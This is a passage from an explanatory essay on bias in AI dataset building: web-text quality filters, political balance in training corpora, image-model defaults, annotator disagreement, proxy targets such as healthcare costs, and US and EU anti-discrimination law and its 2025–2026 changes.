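where p_ref is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web is how common it is on the web. If biographies make up 10% of both, they score 0.5. If chemistry lessons make up 4% of the reference set and 1% of the web, they score 0.8. The chemistry lessons win even though the reference set contains more biographies, because what counts is being unlike ordinary web text.

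The people whose choices shape the reference set therefore have a lot of influence, mostly without knowing it. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. They cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit's users were men.

Some newer filters start from a written definition instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes builders who give a language model their definition of high-quality data and ask it to rate text. The builders of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, used such ratings to train a smaller model that scores every page from 0 to 5, and they kept pages with a score of at least 3. A written definition may be just as narrow as a reference set, but other people can read it and object to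 it.

### Whose writing scores well

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favoured, Gururangan and colleagues needed similar texts by people from different places. They used 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, published between 2010 and 2019, and matched each school to census data by its postcode.

Among the 968 schools with sufficient data, papers scored higher if the school was large or public, or if the area was urban, well educated or wealthy. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. A one-point rise in the average score was associated with 14 percentage points more urban residents, 17 points more adults with degrees, or a doubling of home values.

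The effects add up, though. One school might be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between them.

All the school and area characteristics combined explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict little about any one newspaper. The sample also included only schools that used a particular website template. The result is stronger evidence that the filter has a modest average tilt than that it excludes rural teenagers.

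Subject matter had a much larger effect. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The researchers found little evidence in three comparisons that the filter's scores track something readers value, which makes its choices harder to defend. News sites with good and bad records for factual accuracy had similar scores. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. For essays from an English test, the filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Among essays with the same mark, those about whether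 advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than those about whether to travel in a group.

Other filters also sort by topic. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves. The researchers ran six quality filters and four language detectors on another page from each site. If topic made no difference, a classifier that keeps the top 10% of pages overall would keep 10% of each topic. One that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference set kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites. When the researchers instead discarded the lowest 10%, the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages.

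Some of their results contradict the idea that filters simply favour the powerful. The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but individuals did better under every filter. Scores also did not rise significantly with a country's GDP.

Geography mattered most in language detection. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a basic test for English. Some pages contained foreign names that caused detection errors, and others repeated their text in a second language. All four detectors still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

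The evidence on AAL now covers many more filters than C4's blocklist. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts that their classifier had confidently assigned to AAL or to White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference. Few people would have predicted that, which is a good reason to test filters rather than guess their effects.

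Relaxing the filters would not be enough to accurately represent how speakers of African American Language (AAL) talk. Annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts containing features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

### The political mix

Political content is harder to measure because no page comes with a reliable label. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two broke ties. They sampled the documents from six datasets used to train three open models. Four of the datasets are for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and two are for post-training, in which it learns from example conversations and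 preferred answers.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | Pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| DPO mix | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |
| SFT mix | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |

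The other 94% to 98% of documents went into the "neutral" class, which combines recipes and repair manuals with centrist political writing. The size of this class therefore does not show that a corpus is politically balanced, or how much centrist opinion it contains.

The classifier also makes errors that may affect the ratios in different directions. In a test on news articles, it identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios may be higher. But it also labelled 14% of neutral articles as left or right. Most web pages are probably easier to recognise as neutral than news is, but so few documents are political that even a low rate of false positives could distort the ratio. The researchers did find a similar imbalance in three of the pre-training datasets when they classified news articles by the known leaning of the outlet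 instead of by their text.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they scored a dataset as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. They scored each model by how consistently it agreed or disagreed with statements from European voting guides. Across seven pairings of a model with its data, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.88. The weakest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, was not statistically significant.

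This does not show that the data caused the models' positions, as the researchers acknowledge. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The four pre-training datasets also have very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. A stronger test would train two models on corpora that differ only in their political mix.

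The similarity between the datasets suggests that ordinary filtering has little effect on their overall political direction. Much of the tilt may come from what people publish online. Whether that tilt is a fault depends on what the dataset is meant to do. A balanced corpus would have a ratio of 1, but one meant to mirror a stated population would have to match that population's ratio, which nobody has established.

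The supply of text is also changing, because more websites now block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% did so, and the share varied widely with the outlets' ratings from a media monitoring site.

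| Outlet's rating | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

A builder who takes whatever is available will therefore get less from moderate and accurate outlets, even though no one chose that result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that strongly partisan sites supplied a growing share of FineWeb, a popular corpus made from Common Crawl, although their figures for the increase vary a lot and they do not claim that blocking caused it. Blocking can affect a particular company less than the table suggests, since some newspapers that block other AI crawlers allow OpenAI's under licensing deals. And the share of FineWeb that counted as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

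### The case for filtering

People who build filters can reasonably answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that the unfiltered web is full of spam and that filtered text produces better models. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the second point by training models on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus and finding that scores on a test of school science questions generally rose.

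Models trained on the classifier's selection often became worse at predicting the reference set. They should have become better if the filter worked, as is usually assumed, by finding text like that set. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes mainly from selecting text unlike the junk. This supports the defence of filters as spam removal, but it weakens the claim that Wikipedia or pages favoured by Reddit users are the right model of good writing.

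Mohri and colleagues tested whether filters are needed at all by training models of various sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better with the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. The researchers scored the models on how well they predicted three other text collections, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu, so training on unfiltered text gave better results even on material that filters had selected. Large models even benefited when the researchers added pages whose words had been shuffled.

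This result is not yet a practical reason to abandon filters. For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would give better results only at about 10^30 calculations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important when less computing power is available. But the result does change how filtering can be justified. Filtering saves computing power, and the text it leaves out may still be worth learning from.

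The evidence of better performance also depends on what the tests cover. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that a standard quality classifier passes too little computer code. Its best results came from combining quality-filtered web text with code chosen by a method that favours diversity. Researchers could spot the shortage of code because they routinely test models on it. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL, so a shortage of AAL could go unnoticed while the average score improved.

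The defence therefore justifies having some filter, but not any particular one. A dataset builder can agree that spam should be removed and still ask why the filter also has to remove home inspectors' pages.

### Checks a curator can run

A curator can start by keeping a random sample of the text each filtering step removes. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting both included and excluded text, and their clustering of pages excluded from C4 shows that this is feasible for a large corpus. Reading a few hundred of the removed pages would have revealed that C4's blocklist was discarding medical and legal documents.

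The curator should next compare what share of each group's pages the filter keeps, using "about" pages as Lucy and colleagues did. Suppose it keeps 300 of 1,000 pages by journalists and 60 of 1,000 by nurses. The curator should then compare pages of similar length on similar topics. If the gap disappears, the filter is sorting by length or topic, and the curator can decide whether the corpus needs more about nursing. If the gap remains, something about the way nurses write is probably lowering their pages' scores.

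Each label for a group or dialect needs to be checked separately, preferably by people who know the group well. If native speakers had not read the C4 texts, Deas and colleagues might have mistaken lists of rappers' names for AAL.

Changing only the reference set also helps. If a page scores well against Wikipedia but badly against Reddit-linked pages, its "quality" depends on a choice that the curator should be able to defend. Comparing scores with factual accuracy or examiners' marks, as Gururangan and colleagues did, is also useful if the curator picks a standard that suits the model's purpose.

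Training small models with and without the filter shows how the filter affects performance, especially if the tests include text by the groups whose writing it removes most. The results may not hold for larger models, since Mohri and colleagues found that a filter that helps a small model can limit the performance of a larger one.

Finally, Stranisci and colleagues suggest publishing each word list with the rates at which it flags different groups. The engineers who borrowed Shutterstock's list would then have known whether it flagged some groups more than others.

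## Choosing the categories, the labels and the outcome to predict

After filtering their source material, dataset builders often have to sort it. They choose the categories, hire annotators to label each example, and pick the outcome a model should learn to predict. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bringing the People Back In* that researchers tend to forget these decisions once a dataset is well established, and then treat it as neutral.

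### The category that goes without saying

Linguists call "lioness" a marked word because it has an extra ending that shows the sex, while "lion" is unmarked. Social categories can also be marked or unmarked. The unmarked category is the one people assume when a description leaves an attribute out. If readers picture a white man when they read "a person", then white and male are unmarked.

*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web, had learned such defaults. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the list for an image similar to the list for its own caption. CLIP can therefore rank possible captions for a new photograph by how well they match it.

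The researchers used FairFace, a collection of faces that crowd workers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups. For each face, CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" against seven captions that each named a group. The plain caption came first for 47.9% of White faces, but for less than 17% of Middle Eastern faces and no more than 5% of faces in any other group. In a similar test with gendered captions, it came first for 26.7% of male faces and 15.2% of female ones. Against captions that gave an age, it came first for more than half of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70.

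These differences are a matter of degree, since CLIP still selected a racial caption for slightly more than half of the White faces. But a default can also produce plain errors. Wolfe and Caliskan's *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022) found that such models equate being American with being White. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises one of its experiments, in which a question-answering program that used CLIP identified 97% of White people as American but only 3% of Asian people.

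A more recent test shows that defaults differ between models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts 400 times each on two image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Classification software labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 faces white, but gender varied much more.

| Prompt | Men, OpenAI's model | Men, Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
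| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software misclassified some faces and recognised only two genders, but errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The results support the idea that the default is white, but not that it is always male. They also show that leaving an attribute out of a prompt does not make the output balanced or representative of the world's population.

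Researchers who measure defaults have to choose one themselves as a baseline, and a different baseline would make different words stand out. *Marked Personas* (2023) looks for words that distinguish a language model's descriptions of other groups from its descriptions of White people and men, on the grounds that those two groups are unmarked in web data. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) uses an English prompt that names no country as its baseline.

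The list of available categories also affects how a model classifies people. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested how CLIP sorted faces into racial groups when the list also included labels such as "criminal" and "animal". In one age group, 29.5% of the images received a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to 14.7%, with the same model and photographs.

### Where ImageNet's people came from

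The builders of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took their list of categories from WordNet. WordNet is a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. This gave them 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for people.

WordNet describes language, so it includes slurs. It also includes words like "philanthropist" that nobody could apply to a person from a photograph alone. In 2009, ImageNet's builders removed the categories marked offensive or derogatory in WordNet's definitions, but they missed many other offensive ones.

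Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the people categories in two rounds. First, 12 graduate students in their department, from four countries, flagged any category that was offensive or might cause offence if misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers recommended using only categories with an average rating of at least 4.

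| Stage | Who judged | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list from WordNet | ImageNet's builders | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without 1,593 "unsafe" categories | 12 graduate students | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without 1,081 categories that are hard to picture | Crowd workers | 158 | 133,697 |

Only about one category in 18 survived both rounds. The review replaced reliance on WordNet with the judgement of two small groups of people, which is an improvement but isn't neutral. "Bookworm" scored 3.77, so it would have survived a cut-off of 3.5. The crowd workers gave "daughter" a perfect 5, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether her parents are alive or who they are. They gave "peasant" 3.36 but "cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, 1.70, probably because few of them knew the word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge such problems and planned to let the public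 report other offensive categories.

Their study also explains how categories that pictures can't show got past ImageNet's annotators. An image search for Bahamians returns the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume. Annotators then agree that the pictures fit, and the dataset contains a stereotype that a model can learn easily. One category, "Ancient", was meant for people who lived in ancient times. Many of its pictures showed ancient objects, yet a classifier still recognised the category with 89% accuracy. So neither agreement among annotators nor a high test score shows that a category makes sense.

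### Seven votes to three

Annotators often disagree even when the categories are sensible. The usual solution is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. This works well when a question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority answer from three annotators is right about 90% of the time.

Majority voting works less well when the disagreement is between groups. Suppose 10 annotators judge whether a post is offensive. Seven from one community say no and three from another say yes, so the majority label is "not offensive". If the same thing happens with 1,000 posts, the smaller group disagrees with every label in the dataset, but a model that reproduces those labels gets a perfect test score. The labels reflect the larger group's opinion only because the builder hired more of its members. With three annotators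 from the first community and seven from the second, every label would be "offensive".

A builder who keeps only the vote totals, and not who cast each vote, can't distinguish this pattern from carelessness. If three careless people had voted yes at random, the chance that they were exactly the three from the second community would be 1 in 120. That could happen once, but not on post after post. Small panels make the pattern harder to see. If the builder draws three annotators per post from a large pool with the same 70/30 mix, the second community has a majority on about 22% of panels. Similar posts then get different labels, and a consistent disagreement between two communities looks like noise.

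In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. More conservative annotators also tended to find these posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37. Race made less difference, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 out of 5 from Black annotators and 3.59 from white annotators.

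The results for posts in African American Language (AAL) were much weaker. The researchers expected white annotators to rate these posts as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating the posts as racist was only 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives gave AAL posts somewhat higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism.

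The questions about beliefs overlap somewhat with the ratings, since someone who denies that racism exists will see less of it in a post. The study therefore doesn't show that one causes the other. But whatever the cause, a dataset builder who hired different people would get different labels.

Sap and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

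### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is to publish every annotator's answer. *DICES Dataset* (2023) does this for chatbot safety, using a large and diverse group of raters. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of the dataset has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters came from the United States and India, and each question has an average of about 72 answers. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a user, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though", and the raters judge whether this is unsafe.

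With 72 answers, researchers can compare groups instead of guessing what one dissenter meant. *SimBench* reuses the answers, along with the raters' country, age, gender and education, to test how well language models simulate human behaviour. Other users also need to know who the raters were, so *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a standard field for annotators' demographics. The main drawback is that collecting 72 answers takes 24 times as much work as collecting three.

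Many systems still need a single answer, for example to decide whether to hide a post. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that whoever runs the system should choose the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving six of 12 seats for women. The system learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label a new post. It fills the seats with annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and averages them. It then repeats this with other juries of the same makeup and reports the median of the averages.

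In the example with two communities, a jury with seven members from the first and three from the second would give the post an average offensiveness score of 0.3. A jury with five from each would give it 0.5, and one drawn entirely from the second community would give it 1. A forum used mainly by the second community could reasonably choose the all-second-community jury.

Jury learning makes the choice of jury explicit, but it doesn't determine which jury to choose. It can also miss the differences between annotators that matter. Allocating seats by race would probably have had little effect on the AAL ratings that Sap and colleagues collected, because those varied more with politics than with race. If a dataset has only three annotators from some community, every jury has to rely on the same three people to represent it.

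### When costs stand in for needs

A poorly chosen target variable can do more damage than a few disputed labels, because it affects every prediction. Weerts and colleagues define measurement bias as a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the variable that stands in for it. For example, if a bank's analysts inspect only the transactions they find suspicious, its records will mostly contain the kinds of fraud the analysts expect.

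The best-known case is a commercial program that helped select American patients with complex health needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

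The problem was that the program, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) reproduces the study's key figures. The cost predictions were about right for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. All the patients had insurance, so the likely reasons include trouble getting to a doctor, less trust in the health system and the way doctors treated them.

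Better predictions would not have helped. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hospital spends $1,000 per illness on patients in group A and $500 per illness on patients in group B, and offers extra care to anyone with predicted costs of at least $3,000. Even if it predicts costs perfectly, patients in group A need three illnesses to qualify and patients in group B need six.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on counting chronic illnesses, which treats mild and severe conditions alike. But Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than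 White patients with the same risk score, so the original selection clearly included too few of them.

Neutrality in the sense of blindness or balance would not have prevented this. The program was already blind to race, and adding more records of Black patients would only have improved its predictions of their costs. Comparing error rates would not have revealed the problem either if the errors were measured against costs. Weerts and colleagues conclude that builders in this position need different data rather than more. Finding a better target may not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets, and reports that 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available records, are enough to identify the least biased one.

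Predicting costs made some sense, since the extra care was partly meant for expensive patients. A hospital that only wanted to save money could defend that choice. The mistake was to treat the predictions as a measure of who needed help.

### Which labels have right answers

A dataset builder could object that most labels are matters of fact. A photograph either contains a bicycle or it doesn't, and a laboratory can establish whether a mole was cancerous. Keeping every annotator's answer to such questions would mostly preserve mistakes. This is a good objection, but builders need a way to tell which labels it covers.

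The best test is whether anything besides the annotators' opinions could settle the question. A laboratory result can settle it for the mole, but no instrument measures offensiveness. Ethnicity is harder to place. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that annotators who judged people's ethnicity from photographs agreed so little that the labels were "highly subjective". The people in the photographs could have said how they describe themselves, but their answers would not show how they look to a stranger.

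Builders can also check whether disagreement shrinks when annotators get more time or a sharper image. If it does, the disagreement probably came from mistakes. Testing whether it shrinks under stricter instructions is less informative, because strict instructions can produce agreement on almost anything. Sap and colleagues note that many hate-speech datasets gave annotators detailed definitions, and that some chose annotators for their liberal views. Both practices would make the labels more consistent without making them more correct.

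A builder can sometimes replace a question that has no right answer with a factual one. Instead of asking whether a post is offensive, the builder can survey the second community to find out what share of its members find it offensive. The three annotators in the earlier example all found the post offensive, but three people are weak evidence about a community of thousands.

Accurate data can still make a poor target variable. The hospitals' cost records could have been correct to the dollar and still have been a poor guide to illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. One way to check is to compare the target with an independent measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses, separately for each group.

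The lender with 1,000 records could similarly start by comparing borrowers from A and B who had the same income and loan terms. Its record of who defaulted may be correct, but if it charged group B higher interest rates, the defaults partly reflect those higher rates.

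## Who sets the list of attributes to exclude

Besides choosing categories and labels, a dataset builder has to decide which attributes a model must not use. The lender would probably exclude group membership, but it could also exclude age, accent or number of children. Who gets to choose is a separate question from whether exclusion makes lending fairer. Legislators, curators, companies, users and the people in the data all make this choice in some settings. They differ in what entitles them to make it, what they know, and who can hold them to account.

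### The lists in the statute books

Legislators have the clearest authority to set the list, since voters can remove them and courts apply the laws they pass. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and later employment laws add other attributes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets a separate list for lenders. The European Union's equality directives cover six grounds, but four of them are protected only at work.

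| Attribute | US employment laws | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | EU equality directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Work, goods and services |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Work, goods and services |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Work only |
| Age | From 40 | Yes, with exceptions | Work only |
| Disability | Yes | No | Work only |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, as part of sex | Not named | Work only |
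| Marital status | No | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes | No |
| Genetic information | Yes | No | No |
| Class, caste or dialect | No | No | No |

Political circumstances have strongly influenced which attributes the law protects. Howard Smith, a congressman who opposed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, proposed adding "sex" to Title VII two days before the House passed the bill. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974, and Congress added race two years later.

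These lists omit attributes that matter to dataset builders. None includes class. The closest attribute is income from public assistance, so a lender that marks down applicants for having working-class parents breaks none of these laws unless the practice also affects a listed group. India's constitution bans discrimination by caste, but no American city did so until Seattle in 2023. A builder who copied the American list for a model used in India would therefore miss caste, which matters greatly there. The lists also omit dialect, although speakers can sometimes bring a claim based on race or national origin. A builder who checked only the listed attributes might never have tested whether C4's blocklist removed text in African American Language more often.

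Legislators can learn about broad patterns of discrimination from the groups that lobby them, but they don't know that postcodes in one lender's file reveal who belongs to group B. Legislators also add some attributes to the list late because the people affected have little political influence.

### Intent and effect

A list needs a rule about what counts as discrimination. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a listed attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with that attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

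The American counterparts to direct and indirect discrimination in European law are disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The pairs do not match exactly, because a European court can find direct discrimination without proof of intent.

Disparate impact entered American law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, recounts the case. Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more Black people. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Congress wrote the doctrine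 into Title VII in 1991.

Suppose an employer's test passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 36 of 100 from group B. B's pass rate is 60% of A's, below the 80% required by the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978. Meeting it would have required 48 applicants from B to pass. If applicants from B sue, they first have to show that the test causes the gap. The employer then has to show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on B.

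Deleting the column that records group membership protects a builder from the most obvious kind of disparate treatment claim, but not from disparate impact claims, which are based on results.

### American policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That December, the Justice Department removed the standard from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

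The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July. It had mainly applied the standard to school discipline, because Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled (Ma, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the health department's final rule, also issued in 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases.

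In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel made the legal argument for this policy in advice to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. It wrote that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions based on race to even out results between groups. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. Under the opinion, an employer could defend a practice by showing only that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

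The concern about incentives is reasonable, but the New Haven case also supports the other side. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken Title VII by discarding the test results without strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, so employers already had a reason not to discard a good test. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city felt pressure to act on the basis of race even though it was not liable for disparate impact.

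On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion did not amend the law or end private or state-law claims. Federal agencies have thus largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, but a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over it under Title VII. Unelected officials have changed how the government enforces Title VII without changing its list of protected attributes.

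### Measuring a gap without the column

Anyone checking for disparate impact needs to know who belongs to which group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 each from groups A and B, and approves 400 of them, but has deleted the group column. The total would be the same whether it approved 200 people from each group or 250 from A and 150 from B.

The lender could guess each applicant's group from a surname or postcode, but wrong guesses distort the measurement. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, their true approval rates are 50% and 30%, and the lender guesses correctly for 80% of each group. The 500 people it places in A include 400 from A and 100 from B, so their approval rate is 46%. The rate for the people it places in B is 34%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points, when the true gap is 20. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets approved. If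 the lender also favours some postcodes, guessing from postcodes could make the gap look too large instead.

American lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for an ordinary loan, but they must ask mortgage applicants about it so that regulators can look for discrimination.

One solution is to store the attribute in a separate file that auditors can use but the model cannot. People may still be reluctant to tell a lender their ethnicity, because a leak or a change of policy could expose them. A government can also decide not to collect such data. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed ending its workforce reports (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency voted in December to end them, which frees tens of thousands of companies from reporting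 the demographics of their staff. Employers may still keep those figures, but outsiders will find it harder to compare companies.

### What the EU lets auditors use

European data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can more easily check for gaps between the sexes or between age groups.

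The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, cover "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires the companies that provide these systems to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination banned by EU law, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. The datasets must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The EU's charter of fundamental rights mentions social origin, property and language, so the duty to look for bias could arguably extend to class or dialect, which the equality directives omit.

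The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
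- They limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The amendments extend this permission, with the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from using public services. The wider permission creates no duty to check for bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies advised in January that such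 processing should still have to be strictly necessary. The final text keeps that wording.

The conditions protect applicants but make audits harder. A lender that retrains its model every year might have to delete the ethnic data after one audit and collect it again for the next. The ban on access by other parties could also hinder an outside auditor.

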